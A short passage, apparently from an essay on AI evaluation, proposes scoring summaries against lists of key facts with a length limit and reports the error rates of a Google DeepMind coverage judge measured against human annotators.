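The same approach would work for summaries, and MedFactEval already uses lists of key facts to evaluate medical summaries. A summary that copied its entire source would still pass, so the test would also need a length limit. A leaderboard could reuse each document's list for every model. Writing lists for all 7,731 of Vectara's articles would take a lot of work, but writing them for a few hundred would be manageable.

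A coverage score would also have errors. When Google DeepMind compared its coverage judge with human annotators, the judge's macro-F1 was 72%. It failed 36% of the responses that the annotators thought covered enough of the essential facts, and it passed 17% of those that they thought did not.
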